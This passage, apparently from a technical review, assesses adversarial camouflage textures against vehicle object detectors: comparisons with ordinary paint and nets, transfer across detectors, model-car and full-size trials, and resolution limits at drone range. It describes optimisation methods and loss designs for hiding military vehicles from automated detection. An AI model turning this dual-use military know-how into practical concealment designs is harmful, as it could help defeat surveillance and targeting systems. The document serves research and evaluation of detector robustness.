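Differences in scoring may partly explain why ordinary camouflage lowered a car's detection score by 27 points but did not lower an army truck's. Dimitriu and colleagues merged "car" and "truck" into one class, so a detector that confused the two still got credit. Suryanto and colleagues scored only "car", so a camouflaged car labelled "truck" counted as a miss. Their sample pictures suggest that scoring doesn't explain the whole difference, since the detectors labelled the cars in ordinary camouflage correctly but with less confidence. Ordinary cars also seldom wear camouflage,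 so a pattern may make a car look less like the cars in a detector's training photographs, while a cargo truck with a tarpaulin looks like an army truck with or without camouflage.

Neither study settles this, because each used a single naive pattern. If TACO's result is typical of military vehicles, ordinary paint offers little protection from a detector at close range, and an optimised texture doesn't have to hide much to do better. Ordinary camouflage might work better at a distance, where the truck's wheels and outline are harder to make out.

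### The same colours in a different arrangement

A fairer control uses the same colours and patch sizes as the adversarial texture and differs only in where the colours go. In *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024), Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory ran this kind of comparison on vehicles seen from above.

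The researchers limited the pattern to make it easier to apply to a real car. One limit allowed only squares about 15 cm wide, which a crew could paint or stick on. Another allowed only five colours, which software picked from the background pictures. For each set of limits, the researchers made a random pattern and an optimised one. They then rendered every scene with and without the pattern, keeping the vehicles' positions and the light the same.

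The table gives the fall in average precision compared with unmodified vehicles, averaged over three detectors.

| Limits on the pattern | Random | Optimised | Added by optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 63.2 | 49.5 |
| 15 cm squares | 16.8 | 59.0 | 42.3 |
| Five background colours | 15.8 | 48.5 | 32.6 |
| Both limits | 17.8 | 48.9 | 31.2 |

The last row is the closest to a direct comparison of digital camouflage with an adversarial texture made from the same paints. A random arrangement of five background colours achieved 18 points, and optimising the arrangement added 31. Limiting the colours reduced the optimised texture's effect by about 15 points, and limiting the size of the squares reduced it much less.

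These pictures are also closer than CARLA's to what a drone might see. Each pixel covers 12.5 cm of ground, so a car 4.5 metres long spans 36 pixels, and one of the painted squares is barely larger than a pixel. But the vehicles were civilian. The researchers had also optimised the textures against all three detectors, so the 31 points are comparable to ACTIVE's gain on YOLOv3, not to its smaller gain elsewhere.

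Yeghiazaryan and colleagues also tested the patterns on simpler computer-generated images, the kind the detectors had been trained on. The random patterns lowered detection scores by less than one point and the five-colour squares by 9.6, while the unlimited texture still lowered them by 51. A detector may therefore be able to detect a vehicle despite an ordinary pattern when the scene resembles its training data, but do worse against the same pattern in a less familiar scene. If that holds for real detectors, part of the 27-point effect of naive camouflage in ACTIVE's test could disappear against a detector trained for that task, and restricted textures could also lose much of their effect.

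A study from Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute, applies an even tighter control, but to clothed people. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes patterns that look like the angular "splinter" camouflage some armies have worn. The designer scatters 256 seed points over a sheet and gives each a colour from a fixed palette. Every pixel then takes the colour of its nearest seed, with slight blending at the borders:

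weight of seed i at a pixel = e^(−dᵢ/τ) ÷ Σₖ e^(−dₖ/τ)

Here dᵢ is the distance from the pixel to seed i, and the sum runs over all the seeds. With τ set to 0.001, almost all the weight goes to the nearest seed. The small amount of blending lets the optimiser compute which way to move each seed. It can change only the seeds' positions.

The researchers put the patterns on the clothes of computer-rendered people and scored YOLOv10b, the detector they had optimised the patterns against. For comparison, they used random patterns with the same palette and number of cells. The scores are AP averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, on a scale of 0 to 1. The last two columns give the scores for the same people in front of new backgrounds.

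| Palette | Random | Optimised | Random, new background | Optimised, new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Spring | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Coastal | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Sahara | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Urban 1 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Night 1 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.38 |

Moving the seeds cut the score by roughly half or more with every palette. Across several YOLO detectors from versions 9 to 12, the optimised patterns scored 0.37 lower on average than the random ones. YOLOv9e showed the smallest average drop, 0.18. These comparisons use a random pattern as the baseline rather than plain clothes, so they measure only what optimisation adds.

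The random pattern does not fully control for colour. When a seed moves, the cells around it grow or shrink, so the optimised pattern may contain more of one colour than the random pattern does. A darker sheet might explain some of the fall. In another of the study's experiments, an optimised pattern repainted in a different palette scored about the same as a random one, so the effect probably depends on having particular colours in particular places, not on arrangement alone.

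A single wrong colour does less damage. Lightening the darkest green in one pattern until it was nearly lime raised the score by about 0.17. These results suggest that a crew couldn't repaint an optimised woodland texture in desert colours without optimising it again, but that one slightly wrong shade might be tolerable. The study didn't test dust or fading, which would shift every colour at once.

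Coverage mattered as well. When the researchers trained the patterns as flat squares pasted onto photographs of people, optimisation lowered the score by only 0.02 to 0.06. The clothing test used computer-generated people, and the researchers left printed cloth for later work. A vehicle should be an easier surface than a shirt because it is rigid, but nobody has published the same experiment on one.

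### The missing trial against a net

No published trial compares an optimised texture with a net, foliage or a fielded paint scheme on the same real military vehicle. TACO comes closest for paint, but only in simulation. The studies that mention nets either use a substitute or withhold the results.

Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, digitally placed patches over aircraft in satellite and aerial images. The team included researchers from TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and the Dutch defence ministry. Their baseline was a patch of random coloured noise, which they describe as similar to a camouflage net. They counted whatever the detector found in the unaltered images as correct, so its score without patches was 100.

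The larger patch was a fifth of the width and height of the box around the aircraft. The detector scored 52.3 when this patch carried random noise and 5.6 when it carried an adversarial pattern. The smaller patch was half the larger one's width and height, and the detector scored 94.0 with noise and 37.8 with an adversarial pattern. Random noise produced about half of the larger patch's effect but only about a tenth of the smaller one's. A small patch hides little of the aircraft, so nearly all of its effect must come from its pattern.

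Adhikari and colleagues conclude that patches seem more practical than nets for hiding large aircraft. They may be right about the labour, since a net big enough for a transport plane is hard to put up. But a flat square of noise covering 4% of the box leaves the wings and tail visible, while a net is meant to hide them. The experiment shows that the adversarial pattern beat noise, but it provides almost no evidence about nets.

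A former researcher at the company Advai describes a more direct comparison in *3D Adversarial Camouflage*. A picture on the page shows a bare vehicle, one in military camouflage that the detector still finds, and one in adversarial camouflage that it misses. The page presents the picture as an illustration of the project's goal and gives no detection rates, because a non-disclosure agreement covers the construction and evaluation. In *AI – Resistant Camouflage*, Belgium's Royal Military Academy outlines a programme to find weaknesses in detection networks and design camouflage to exploit them, first for the static case, then for moving systems and thermal imaging. Defence researchers seem interested in the question, and some of the answers may be classified or commercial.

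Comparing results from separate studies can't fill the gap, because their scores can't be ranked against each other. Stein and colleagues found that netting lowered a detector's score by 26 points, and ACTIVE lowered YOLOv3's by 71. Stein and colleagues used real photographs of military vehicles and a score that falls when a detector confuses one tank with another, while ACTIVE used a simulated civilian car and a score that requires only a box labelled "car". The detectors were also different, and only Stein and colleagues measured how much of the loss further training could recover.

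In a useful trial, experimenters would photograph one truck in the same place bare, in service paint, under a net, with an adversarial texture, and with the texture under the net. They would then count how often each detector, including one trained on netted vehicles, found the truck at all. Until somebody publishes one, armies have reason to think a texture could improve on paint, but no evidence that it could replace nets.

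### Printing a texture on a net, or wearing both

A vehicle could have both an adversarial texture and a camouflage net if a manufacturer can print the texture on the net. Saab's *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI* calls adversarial camouflage an important avenue to explore, and describes it as an approach in which patterns designed to mislead AI are built into netting and other products. Saab gives no test results for such a product.

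The optimisation methods described earlier assume a rigid surface of known shape, but a net hangs in different folds every time a crew puts it up, and its holes and cut edges break up any printed pattern. Designers could in principle add the folds to the conditions they average over, as the makers of one adversarial T-shirt did when they modelled how cloth deforms on a moving person. A repeated pattern like ACTIVE's would suit a roll of netting better than one that has to line up with a particular door or bonnet. The limited palettes in the Fraunhofer and Carnegie Mellon studies suggest that a designer could start from dyes that already meet a net's colour requirements and optimise only where each one goes.

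Saab suggests varying the pattern and scale of camouflage, because uniformity may help AI to work out that something is hidden. A manufacturer that printed the same optimised pattern on every net would create that uniformity.

Putting an ordinary net over a textured vehicle would waste most of the texture, because the detector's image would mostly show the net. Suppose the net's material covers 70% of the surface and has a brightness of 0.3, and two neighbouring patches of the texture have brightness 0.6 and 0.2. From far enough away for the holes to blur, the patches appear as 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.39 and 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.27. The difference between them falls from 0.40 to 0.12, and shade under the net would reduce it further.

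A crew could still use both, relying on the texture while driving and putting up the net once parked, because they can't drive under a net on poles. This works only if the texture leaves the windows clear. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues judge that full-coverage patterns suit only stationary vehicles, which a net can already cover. In their test without limits on size or colour, keeping the pattern off parts such as windows reduced the fall in AP from 63 points to 41.

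Their work also hints that a printed net could do more than a painted hull, because a net changes a vehicle's shape. They let the optimiser push a car's surface outwards by up to a fifth of its width while it arranged the same five colours in squares. AP then fell by 71 points, compared with 49 before. The optimiser chose where the bulges went, but the shape of a real net depends on its poles and how carefully the crew puts it up, so a real net might gain much less.

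## Does it work against a detector it was not optimised for?

An adversarial texture often works against a detector it was not optimised for, if that detector was trained on largely the same images. In simulation, a texture optimised on YOLOv3 reduced the scores of four other detectors almost to zero, but two stronger detectors kept most of theirs. The results were less encouraging in the few tests on networks that defence laboratories trained for military targets, where the effect dropped sharply from one network to the next.

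### Why a texture can transfer

Two detectors trained on the same photographs tend to use the same cues, such as wheel arches, windscreens and the dark gap under the body. A texture that disrupts one detector's use of those cues will probably disrupt the other's.

Gradients give a rough measure of how much carries over. Suppose a designer takes one small step in the direction that lowers detector A's confidence fastest. The effect on detector B is approximately:

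change in B = change in A × (length of B's gradient ÷ length of A's gradient) × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the gradients are equally long and cos θ is 0.3, a step that lowers A's confidence by 0.10 lowers B's by 0.03. If cos θ is negative, the step raises B's confidence. An optimisation runs for thousands of steps, and once it has exhausted the weaknesses that the detectors share, it can keep exploiting those that only A has.

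*Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which attacks made for one detector worked better on another the more the two detectors' training sets overlapped. Attacks on image classifiers, which label a whole picture without locating objects in it, also transferred better when the models had similar architectures and when the image was altered more strongly.

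Training can matter even when the architecture stays the same. *Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis and van Oers, 2025), part of the Belgian Royal Military Academy's camouflage programme, took a patch technique from convolutional networks, which build up a picture from neighbouring pixels. It applied the technique to four vision transformers, which compare all parts of a picture with one another. The networks classified pictures by whether they showed a person, and the patches fooled them in 40% to 99.97% of cases. Two of the four share a design but differ in their earlier training, and their rates were 66% and 40%. The study tested whether the technique works on another type of network, which is easier than making a finished pattern work on a network it was not optimised for.

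### R-PGA on eight detectors

Lou and colleagues optimised R-PGA, the texture based on Gaussian splatting, against YOLOv3 alone. They then tested it on seven other detectors, using 4,320 simulated pictures of a car from 5 to 20 metres away in six kinds of weather and light. The first six detectors in the table were trained on COCO, a large public set of everyday photographs. The scores are AP@0.5.

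| Detector | Bare car | R-PGA | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (optimised against) | 52.5 | 2.3 | 96% |
| YOLOX | 74.0 | 3.3 | 96% |
| Faster R-CNN | 57.1 | 2.2 | 96% |
| Mask R-CNN | 62.7 | 5.7 | 91% |
| Deformable DETR | 58.8 | 2.1 | 96% |
| Pyramid Vision Transformer | 73.1 | 25.2 | 66% |
| GLIP | 93.9 | 67.5 | 28% |
| DINO | 89.9 | 74.2 | 17% |

The R-PGA texture worked about as well on four of the unseen detectors as on the one it was optimised against. As in ACTIVE's test, an ordinary pattern might produce part of the drop in scores. Lou and colleagues did not test one, but the older FCA texture gives a rough indication. FCA was also optimised against YOLOv3 but lowered its score by less than three points, so the optimisation had little effect that could transfer to other detectors. Yet FCA lowered the scores of Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN by 22 points each. If an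 ordinary pattern would lower Faster R-CNN's score by about 22 points, R-PGA's optimisation lowered it by another 33.

The bare car's scores are also low for the first six detectors, probably because the camera angles ran from level to straight down. When a detector already performs poorly from an angle, it takes little more disturbance to make it miss the car.

GLIP and DINO detected the bare car much better, and the texture affected them much less. GLIP was trained to match written phrases to regions of a picture. DINO is a refined relative of Deformable DETR, not the image-recognition model of the same name. Lou and colleagues call both of them foundation models, meaning large networks trained on broad data. They acknowledge that the two are more robust, but conclude that R-PGA still compromises even the most advanced vision systems. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the table,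 since DINO scored higher on the textured car than YOLOv3 did on the bare one.

Lou and colleagues also report that R-PGA beat every rival texture on GLIP and DINO. The ranking of the rivals is less certain, because the paper gives two different YOLOv3 scores for several of them. Its physical test used only YOLOv3, so all the evidence that R-PGA transfers to other detectors comes from simulation.

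### Optimising against several detectors at once

DINO's resistance may be partly specific to textures optimised on YOLOv3 alone. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) optimised a texture on both YOLOv3 and Swin-T, a detector built on a vision transformer. The texture lowered AP from 80.7 to 16.6 on a version of DINO not used in the optimisation. The cars, the renderers and probably the versions of DINO differed between the two studies, so the addition of Swin-T may not explain the whole difference in results.

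The main texture in that study used four detectors: YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet. To choose them, Liu and colleagues compared the gradients of a larger pool of detectors. They started with the least similar pair, then repeatedly added the detector whose closest match in the group was the most distant. Two of the loss terms do most of the work:

- The detection loss lowers the confidence of every box that overlaps the car with an IoU above 0.3, whatever class the detector gives it.
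- The feature loss acts earlier in the network. It reduces the average strength of the internal responses over the car's area and flattens their peaks.

The texture was tested in 20 simulated places that were not used to optimise it, with the camera 5 to 40 metres from the car. An attack counted as successful if the detector's confidence fell below 50%. The table gives the success rate, in percent, for the full method and for versions with one part removed.

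| Version | The four detectors used | Unseen convolutional networks | Unseen transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.0 |
| Without the feature loss | 57.9 | 68.8 | 64.9 |
| Without the detection loss | 40.7 | 41.7 | 47.0 |
| Gradients aligned over the whole texture at once | 62.9 | 71.0 | 73.7 |

The unseen detectors were easier to fool than the four used in the optimisation. This may be because the method for selecting those four favours detectors that are unlike the rest, and some of those are hard to fool.

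Liu and colleagues credit the feature loss with improving transfer, but removing it weakened the attack by 19 points on the four known detectors and by only 13 to 15 on the unseen ones. The loss therefore seems to have strengthened the texture in general. The last row shows the benefit of resolving conflicts between detectors locally. Fooling two detectors may require opposite changes on a door and the same change on the roof, so the full method aligns their gradients separately in small squares of the texture.

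Adding detectors helped only when they differed from those already used. A texture optimised on two closely related detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, transferred far worse than one optimised on two dissimilar detectors. Going from two detectors to four raised the success rate with each addition, but a fifth barely changed it. But when Liu and colleagues optimised a multi-model version of TACO on a more varied set of detectors without resolving the conflicts between them, it transferred less well than a rival texture optimised on YOLOv3 alone.

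If a designer can use only one detector, YOLOv3 may be a poor choice. In the same study, a texture optimised against Swin-T fooled convolutional networks more often than one optimised against YOLOv3, even though YOLOv3 is itself convolutional. Swin-T's gradients were closer than YOLOv3's to those of the other convolutional networks in the pool. Since FCA, ACTIVE and R-PGA all used YOLOv3, their results may understate how well a texture optimised against a single detector can transfer to others.

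The texture optimised on YOLOv3 and Swin-T transferred less consistently to a different task, segmentation. Across three segmentation networks, the overlap between the pixels labelled as car and the true car fell from 85% to 55% for one network but only from 84% to 80% for another. When Liu and colleagues replaced YOLOv3 with a segmentation network in the optimisation, overlap for those two fell further, to 27% and 63%, but the DINO detector's AP rose from 16.6 to 24.2. With a fixed area of paint, some of the gain against one kind of network comes at the expense of effectiveness against another.

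### Vision-language models and 3D detectors

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in words, so it has no detection box for a texture to suppress. Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, designed a texture against Dolphins, one such model for driverless cars. Their loss targets the model's encoder, which turns the picture into features, and its projector, which passes those features to the language part. The optimisation makes the features of the textured car as different as possible from those of the bare car, so it doesn't depend on any particular question.

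They used simulated pictures of a car 5 and 10 metres away and counted how often each texture caused a wrong answer in three kinds of task.

| Texture | Planning | Prediction | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FCA | 26% | 24% | 4% |
| RAUCA | 14% | 40% | 18% |
| Optimised on Dolphins | 78% | 56% | 28% |

Perception is the task closest to concealment, and it was the hardest to disrupt. The two textures designed for ordinary detectors caused perception errors in 4% and 18% of cases, and even the texture made with full access to Dolphins caused them in only 28%. The random texture changed the wording of the answers, but a language model still rated their agreement with the originals at 8.2 out of 10 on average. The optimised texture reduced that average to 4.3.

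Kong and colleagues say that their attack works mainly in white-box settings, despite the word "universal" in the title, and leave better transfer to other models for future work. An analyst who asked a different model whether a picture contained a truck might therefore get the right answer even if a texture had fooled the usual detector.

Attacks with a more precise aim than hiding a vehicle may transfer even less. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a texture that makes a driverless car misjudge where another vehicle is. On detectors it was not made for, the texture shifted the vehicle's perceived position by at most 13 centimetres by the final frame. The texture still worked when the researchers adapted it to another type of vehicle, so the change of detector was the bigger obstacle.

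### RAND's test of attacker knowledge

An older experiment at RAND seems to suggest that ignorance costs an attacker little. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and it classified 73% of the test pictures correctly. They then altered the pictures with the fast gradient sign method, which nudges every pixel in whichever direction increases the network's error:

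altered picture = picture + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

The constant ε sets the size of the perturbation. The gradient was calculated on a substitute network to represent an attacker with incomplete knowledge.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the trained parameter values | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
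| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker who knew nothing about the network still cut its accuracy from 73% to 18%, and full knowledge of the network lowered it by only another ten points. Random guessing would give about 10%. When Zhang and colleagues heavily blurred the uninformed attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor or resolution, accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%.

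The attack in this test had advantages that paint lacks. It changed every pixel, including the background, directly in the image file. It also computed a new alteration for each picture, whereas a texture on a vehicle has to work from every angle. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide and show one main object each, so the network never had to find a small target in a large scene. Zhang and colleagues call the model simplistic and recommend that the US Defense Department repeat the test on the models it uses.

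Results for classifiers may not hold for detectors either. Ding, Chen and colleagues found that transferable attacks designed to disturb a classifier's internal features worked poorly when applied directly to detectors, largely because detectors' features are fundamentally different.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a defence that swaps models. The defender splits the training data into three parts, trains a network on each, and switches to another if the attacker steals the one in use. The stolen network is then of little use to the attacker, but each network has learned from only a third of the data. Under the uninformed attack, these networks scored 10 to 12%, compared with 18% for the single network trained on all the data.

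### Patterns for frigates

In 2019, researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) showed that a pattern covering only part of a frigate could make a classifier mistake it for a civilian ship when they had full access to that classifier. They then tried such patterns on other classifiers and found much weaker transfer (Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues, 2020, *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*).

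They hand-marked an area on each of 500 photographs of frigates and trained a generator network to fill it with a pattern. The classifiers were ResNets, a standard type of convolutional network, with 18 to 101 layers. Some were trained on 3,600 pictures of frigates and cruise ships, and others on 93,000 pictures of military and civilian vessels. Filling the marked area with an ordinary pattern, either a checkerboard or a piece of a cruise ship, didn't fool any of them.

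A pattern made on the 18-layer frigate-and-cruise-ship classifier fooled that classifier on five of six test pictures. It fooled a 34-layer network trained on the same data on one of the six, and it fooled none of the three networks trained on the larger set. A second pattern, made on the 18-layer network trained on the larger set, easily fooled that network but fooled the 18-layer frigate-and-cruise-ship network on only one picture. It affected a 50-layer network trained on different data more than one trained on the same data, which Løkken and colleagues had not expected. They describe the results, which come from only six pictures, as somewhat inconclusive.

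Løkken and colleagues made a third pattern using four classifiers at once, aiming only to reduce their confidence that the ship was military. Each classifier labelled at least two of the six frigates as civilian. The pattern was tested only on those four classifiers, so the result doesn't show that it works on others.

RAND's uninformed attacker did far better than FFI's, probably in large part because the two attacks differed in what they could alter. A vehicle's texture is closer to FFI's case, since it does not change the background or, usually, the wheels and windows.

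### Detectors trained on military vehicles

In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) of TNO used detectors closer to those an army would face. They trained three YOLOv3 detectors on video of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, at distances of 1 to 4.5 km. One detector used visible light by day, one mid-wave infrared by day and one mid-wave infrared at night. The attack laid a faint pattern over the whole frame, changing no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. An attacker would have to tamper with the camera feed to apply this pattern, so the study tests transfer between detectors but not painted textures.

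van Lier and colleagues made each pattern using two of the vehicles and tested it on the other seven. Against its own detector, a pattern lowered the mAP by 75 to 97% on average. When they moved a pattern between the day and night infrared sets, the reduction was only about 40%, and between infrared and visible light it was 2 to 29%.

All three detectors had the same architecture and started from the same public weights, trained on COCO. The pictures changed along with the detectors, so either change could have caused the loss. Either way, sharing an architecture and starting weights was not enough to preserve the effect.

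An army's private photographs therefore protect its detector to some extent, but the detector is usually a public one that has been trained further. Stein and colleagues also started from a public detector, and had few real photographs for the further training. A designer can download the same public detector and train it on pictures of similar vehicles. This should give a better substitute than YOLOv3 with its everyday classes, though how much better is unknown.

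R-PGA's loss lowers only the confidence in the correct class, so a detector with separate classes for a T-72 and a T-90 might still draw a box around the vehicle but label it as the wrong tank. The loss that Liu and colleagues use suppresses every box on the vehicle, which makes it better suited to attacking a military detector.

Most of the textures in this section were also made for cameras at roughly street level or looking down at a moderate angle. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) calls overhead detectors a relatively underexplored target for such attacks. A military system may add a thermal channel, where the printed colours may not show, or a tracker, which can make the texture more or less effective depending on the tracker's settings.

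Running several detectors at once is a more direct defence against textures that transfer between detectors. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining models that work at different image scales. If a texture hides a truck from one detector in 82% of pictures and from another in 80%, and the failures are independent, it hides the truck from both in only 66%. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, the figure would be 80%, and detectors with similar training will be closer to that case. The opponent gains most by adding a detector that the texture hardly affects. In Lou and colleagues' simulation, a system that ran DINO alongside YOLOv3 would still have found the car in most pictures, but it would have needed more computing and probably raised more false alarms.

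## Does it work on a real vehicle at military range?

Printed textures have hidden model cars from detectors at close range, and one texture hid a full-size car about half the time. Nobody seems to have published a test of a fully textured vehicle from hundreds of metres away, the range at which military drones search. In the best-documented drone trial, smaller patches on a Jeep stopped working once the drone climbed above about 30 metres.

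### Model cars

Suryanto and colleagues 3D-printed two Tesla Model 3 cars at one-tenth scale, one bare and one with the ACTIVE texture. They took 480 photographs with an iPhone in five places, 240 of each car, from every side and at angles from level to 30 degrees above the horizontal. They had optimised the texture only against YOLOv3. The table gives AP@0.5.

| Detector | Bare car | Textured car |
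|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 90.83 | 8.75 |
| MobileNetV2 | 80.83 | 26.27 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 96.25 | 26.25 |
| YOLOX-L | 96.25 | 40.41 |
| YOLOv7 | 95.00 | 48.75 |

Nearly all of these scores match a whole number of photographs out of 240, so AP here is probably the share of photographs in which the detector found the car. If so, YOLOv7 found the bare car in 228 photographs and the textured one in 117.

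The texture lost little of its effect when it moved from the simulator to a printed car. YOLOv7 had scored 42 on the simulated textured cars, and YOLOv3 did worse on the printed car than on the simulated ones. The comparison favored the printed car, because the simulated cameras went up to 45 degrees and Suryanto and colleagues printed the texture that had given YOLOv3 its lowest score.

Lou and colleagues ran a harsher test on a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5. They printed R-PGA and five rival textures as stickers and took about 1,200 photographs of each, in strong, normal and low light. One rival was GCAC, from *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), which also used 1:24 cars in its physical tests. The scores are AP@0.5 for the YOLOv3 detector.

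| Texture | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| DTA | 78.7 | 80.4 | 90.7 | 83.3 |
| GRAC | 61.4 | 45.0 | 81.6 | 62.7 |
| GCAC | 63.5 | 23.5 | 81.5 | 56.2 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 36.1 | 22.1 | 45.3 | 34.5 |
| ACTIVE | 34.7 | 24.3 | 39.6 | 32.8 |
| R-PGA | 30.3 | 18.5 | 36.4 | 28.4 |

Every texture worked worst in low light. GCAC did slightly better than ACTIVE in normal light but had little effect in low light. The detector found the bare car equally well at all three light levels, so the textures themselves must have become less effective. A texture would therefore give the least protection to a vehicle that moves at dusk to avoid drones.

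R-PGA cut YOLOv3's score by 96% in simulation and by 69% on the model car. Lou and colleagues call RAUCA-E2E the strongest rival and report that R-PGA beat it by 6.1 points, but in their own figures ACTIVE came second, 4.4 points behind R-PGA.

The multi-detector texture described earlier lost less of its effectiveness outside simulation. Liu and colleagues printed it on matte film and wrapped it around a factory-made 1:18 model vehicle. It succeeded in 66% of cases against the four detectors used in the optimisation, 73% against other convolutional networks and 71% against other transformers. Those rates are 9 to 11 points lower than in simulation. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the decline to differences between the simulated scenes and the places where they took the photographs.

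Other physical tests are too small or too artificial to add much. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* reports a 100% success rate, but the camouflage was projected onto an 18 cm printed car in front of a whiteboard. The paper says there were too few pictures to calculate a reliable AP. Small tests also leave room for selective reporting. Zhang and colleagues at RAND failed to reproduce some published attacks of various kinds and concluded that some results were probably cherry-picked.

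The only military vehicles in this kind of test have been scale models. Yu and Chopra, of the US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center, call their work in *Adversarial artificial intelligence* an initial foray. They changed the appearance of 1:35 plastic models of an M2 Bradley and an M1064 mortar carrier, photographed them with a smartphone and studied how the changes degraded a convolutional network's performance.

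### What a scale model leaves out

A small model can cover as few pixels as a distant vehicle. With the same camera, a 1:24 car at 42 metres looks as large as a real car at 1,000 metres. But Lou and colleagues kept the camera 20 to 50 cm from their model, which corresponds to only 5 to 12 metres at full size.

The equivalent full-size range in ACTIVE's test is unclear because Suryanto and colleagues give distances of 5 to 12.5 metres without saying whether they had already scaled them up. If those were the real distances to the model car, the test covered the equivalent of 50 to 125 metres. If they were already scaled up, the phone was about a metre from the model.

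Even at the right distance, a model would not reproduce the way a kilometre of haze lowers contrast or warm ground makes the image shimmer. Drone video also suffers from vibration and from the compression needed to send it over a radio link, both of which tend to remove fine detail first.

A sticker on a 20 cm toy is new, clean and in one piece, while a truck needs many printed sheets that have to meet at the joins and fit over hinges, handles and dents. In a close-up, the background may also be out of focus, which changes the information available to the detector.

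### A full-size Audi

*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* describes a recent test of an adversarial texture on a real Audi. The researchers printed the texture on flat sheets, stuck them to the car, and recorded it with a rig of several cameras, like those on a driverless car. They took 150 samples of the car in normal paint and 150 with the texture, at various angles and distances.

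The researchers tested the texture against networks that merge all the cameras' views into a top-down map of the surroundings. The texture succeeded 51% of the time on average against networks they had not optimised it for. A success meant that the network found the car in normal paint but missed it with the texture.

This is better evidence than any toy-car test, because the sheets had to fit real panels in real light. It is still weak evidence about drones, because the cameras were at about the height of a car roof and looked across a road, whereas a drone's camera would see mostly the roof and bonnet. The test also compared the sheets with normal paint, so any bold pattern might have produced part of the 51%.

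### RAND's Jeep

The closest thing to a military trial is a test that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2022. They had a professional drone photographer film a Jeep Wrangler from heights of up to 400 feet (122 metres) as it drove around a remote property with buildings, dense foliage and open high desert. They fixed printed patches to the Jeep in some runs and laid them on the ground along its route in others.

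They trained three Faster R-CNN detectors, each on a different set of overhead pictures to suit a different height. They designed the patches with full knowledge of all three detectors, which is the best case for the side that is hiding.

In computer tests, the patches reduced detection almost to zero, but this overstated their effect because the team had pasted them into the same pictures that the detectors had trained on. In flight, the patches disturbed the detectors only below about 100 feet (30 metres), because above that height the camera could no longer resolve the patterns clearly.

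Even the successes were partial. In the sample frames from 100 feet, two of the detectors detected the patched Jeep as two objects instead of one, and a drone could still aim at either box.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a patch might have to be as large as a football field to work from operational distances, and that a moving vehicle could not usefully carry such patterns on its roof or in its camouflage paint. The first conclusion follows from the geometry if the camera stays the same, since a pattern has to grow in proportion to its distance. The trial does not fully support the second, because it tested patches that covered only part of the Jeep. Nobody has flown the same test with a texture over the whole body. The report gives no detection rates for each altitude, so the 100-foot limit is an observation from the footage rather than a measured threshold.

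### How many pixels the texture gets

The ground that one pixel covers depends on distance and on the camera's angle of view:

metres per pixel = 2 × distance × tan(half the angle of view) ÷ pixels across the image

The table applies this to a camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide, and to a seven-metre vehicle with a texture made of 15 cm squares.

| Distance | Ground per pixel | Vehicle's length | One square |
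|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 1.8 cm | 388 pixels | 8.3 pixels |
| 100 m | 6 cm | 116 pixels | 2.5 pixels |
| 400 m | 24 cm | 29 pixels | 0.6 pixels |
| 1,000 m | 60 cm | 12 pixels | 0.25 pixels |

At 1,000 metres, each pixel averages about 16 squares, so the arrangement within each group of 16 is lost. If the squares' colours vary independently, the contrast between neighbouring pixels is a quarter of that between neighbouring squares. The image then shows mostly the vehicle's average colour, which ordinary paint can match to the background more cheaply.

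A designer could use bigger blocks, but would then have fewer colour values to optimise. Only about 48 blocks 60 cm wide would fit on a vehicle's side, giving 144 values, compared with 12,288 in a pattern of 64 by 64 squares. The blocks would have to be even larger because they would rarely line up with the camera's pixels.

Resolution alone probably doesn't explain why RAND's patches failed at such short range. If the drone's camera had the view assumed here, a four-metre Jeep would still have been about 220 pixels long at 100 feet. In the overhead simulations by Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, a car spanned only 36 pixels, yet optimised textures lowered average precision by about 50 to 60 points. The camera in the table would give that resolution at about 210 metres. Those textures covered the whole car, and the researchers had optimised them on similarly coarse images. RAND's patches were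 smaller and may have depended on finer detail.

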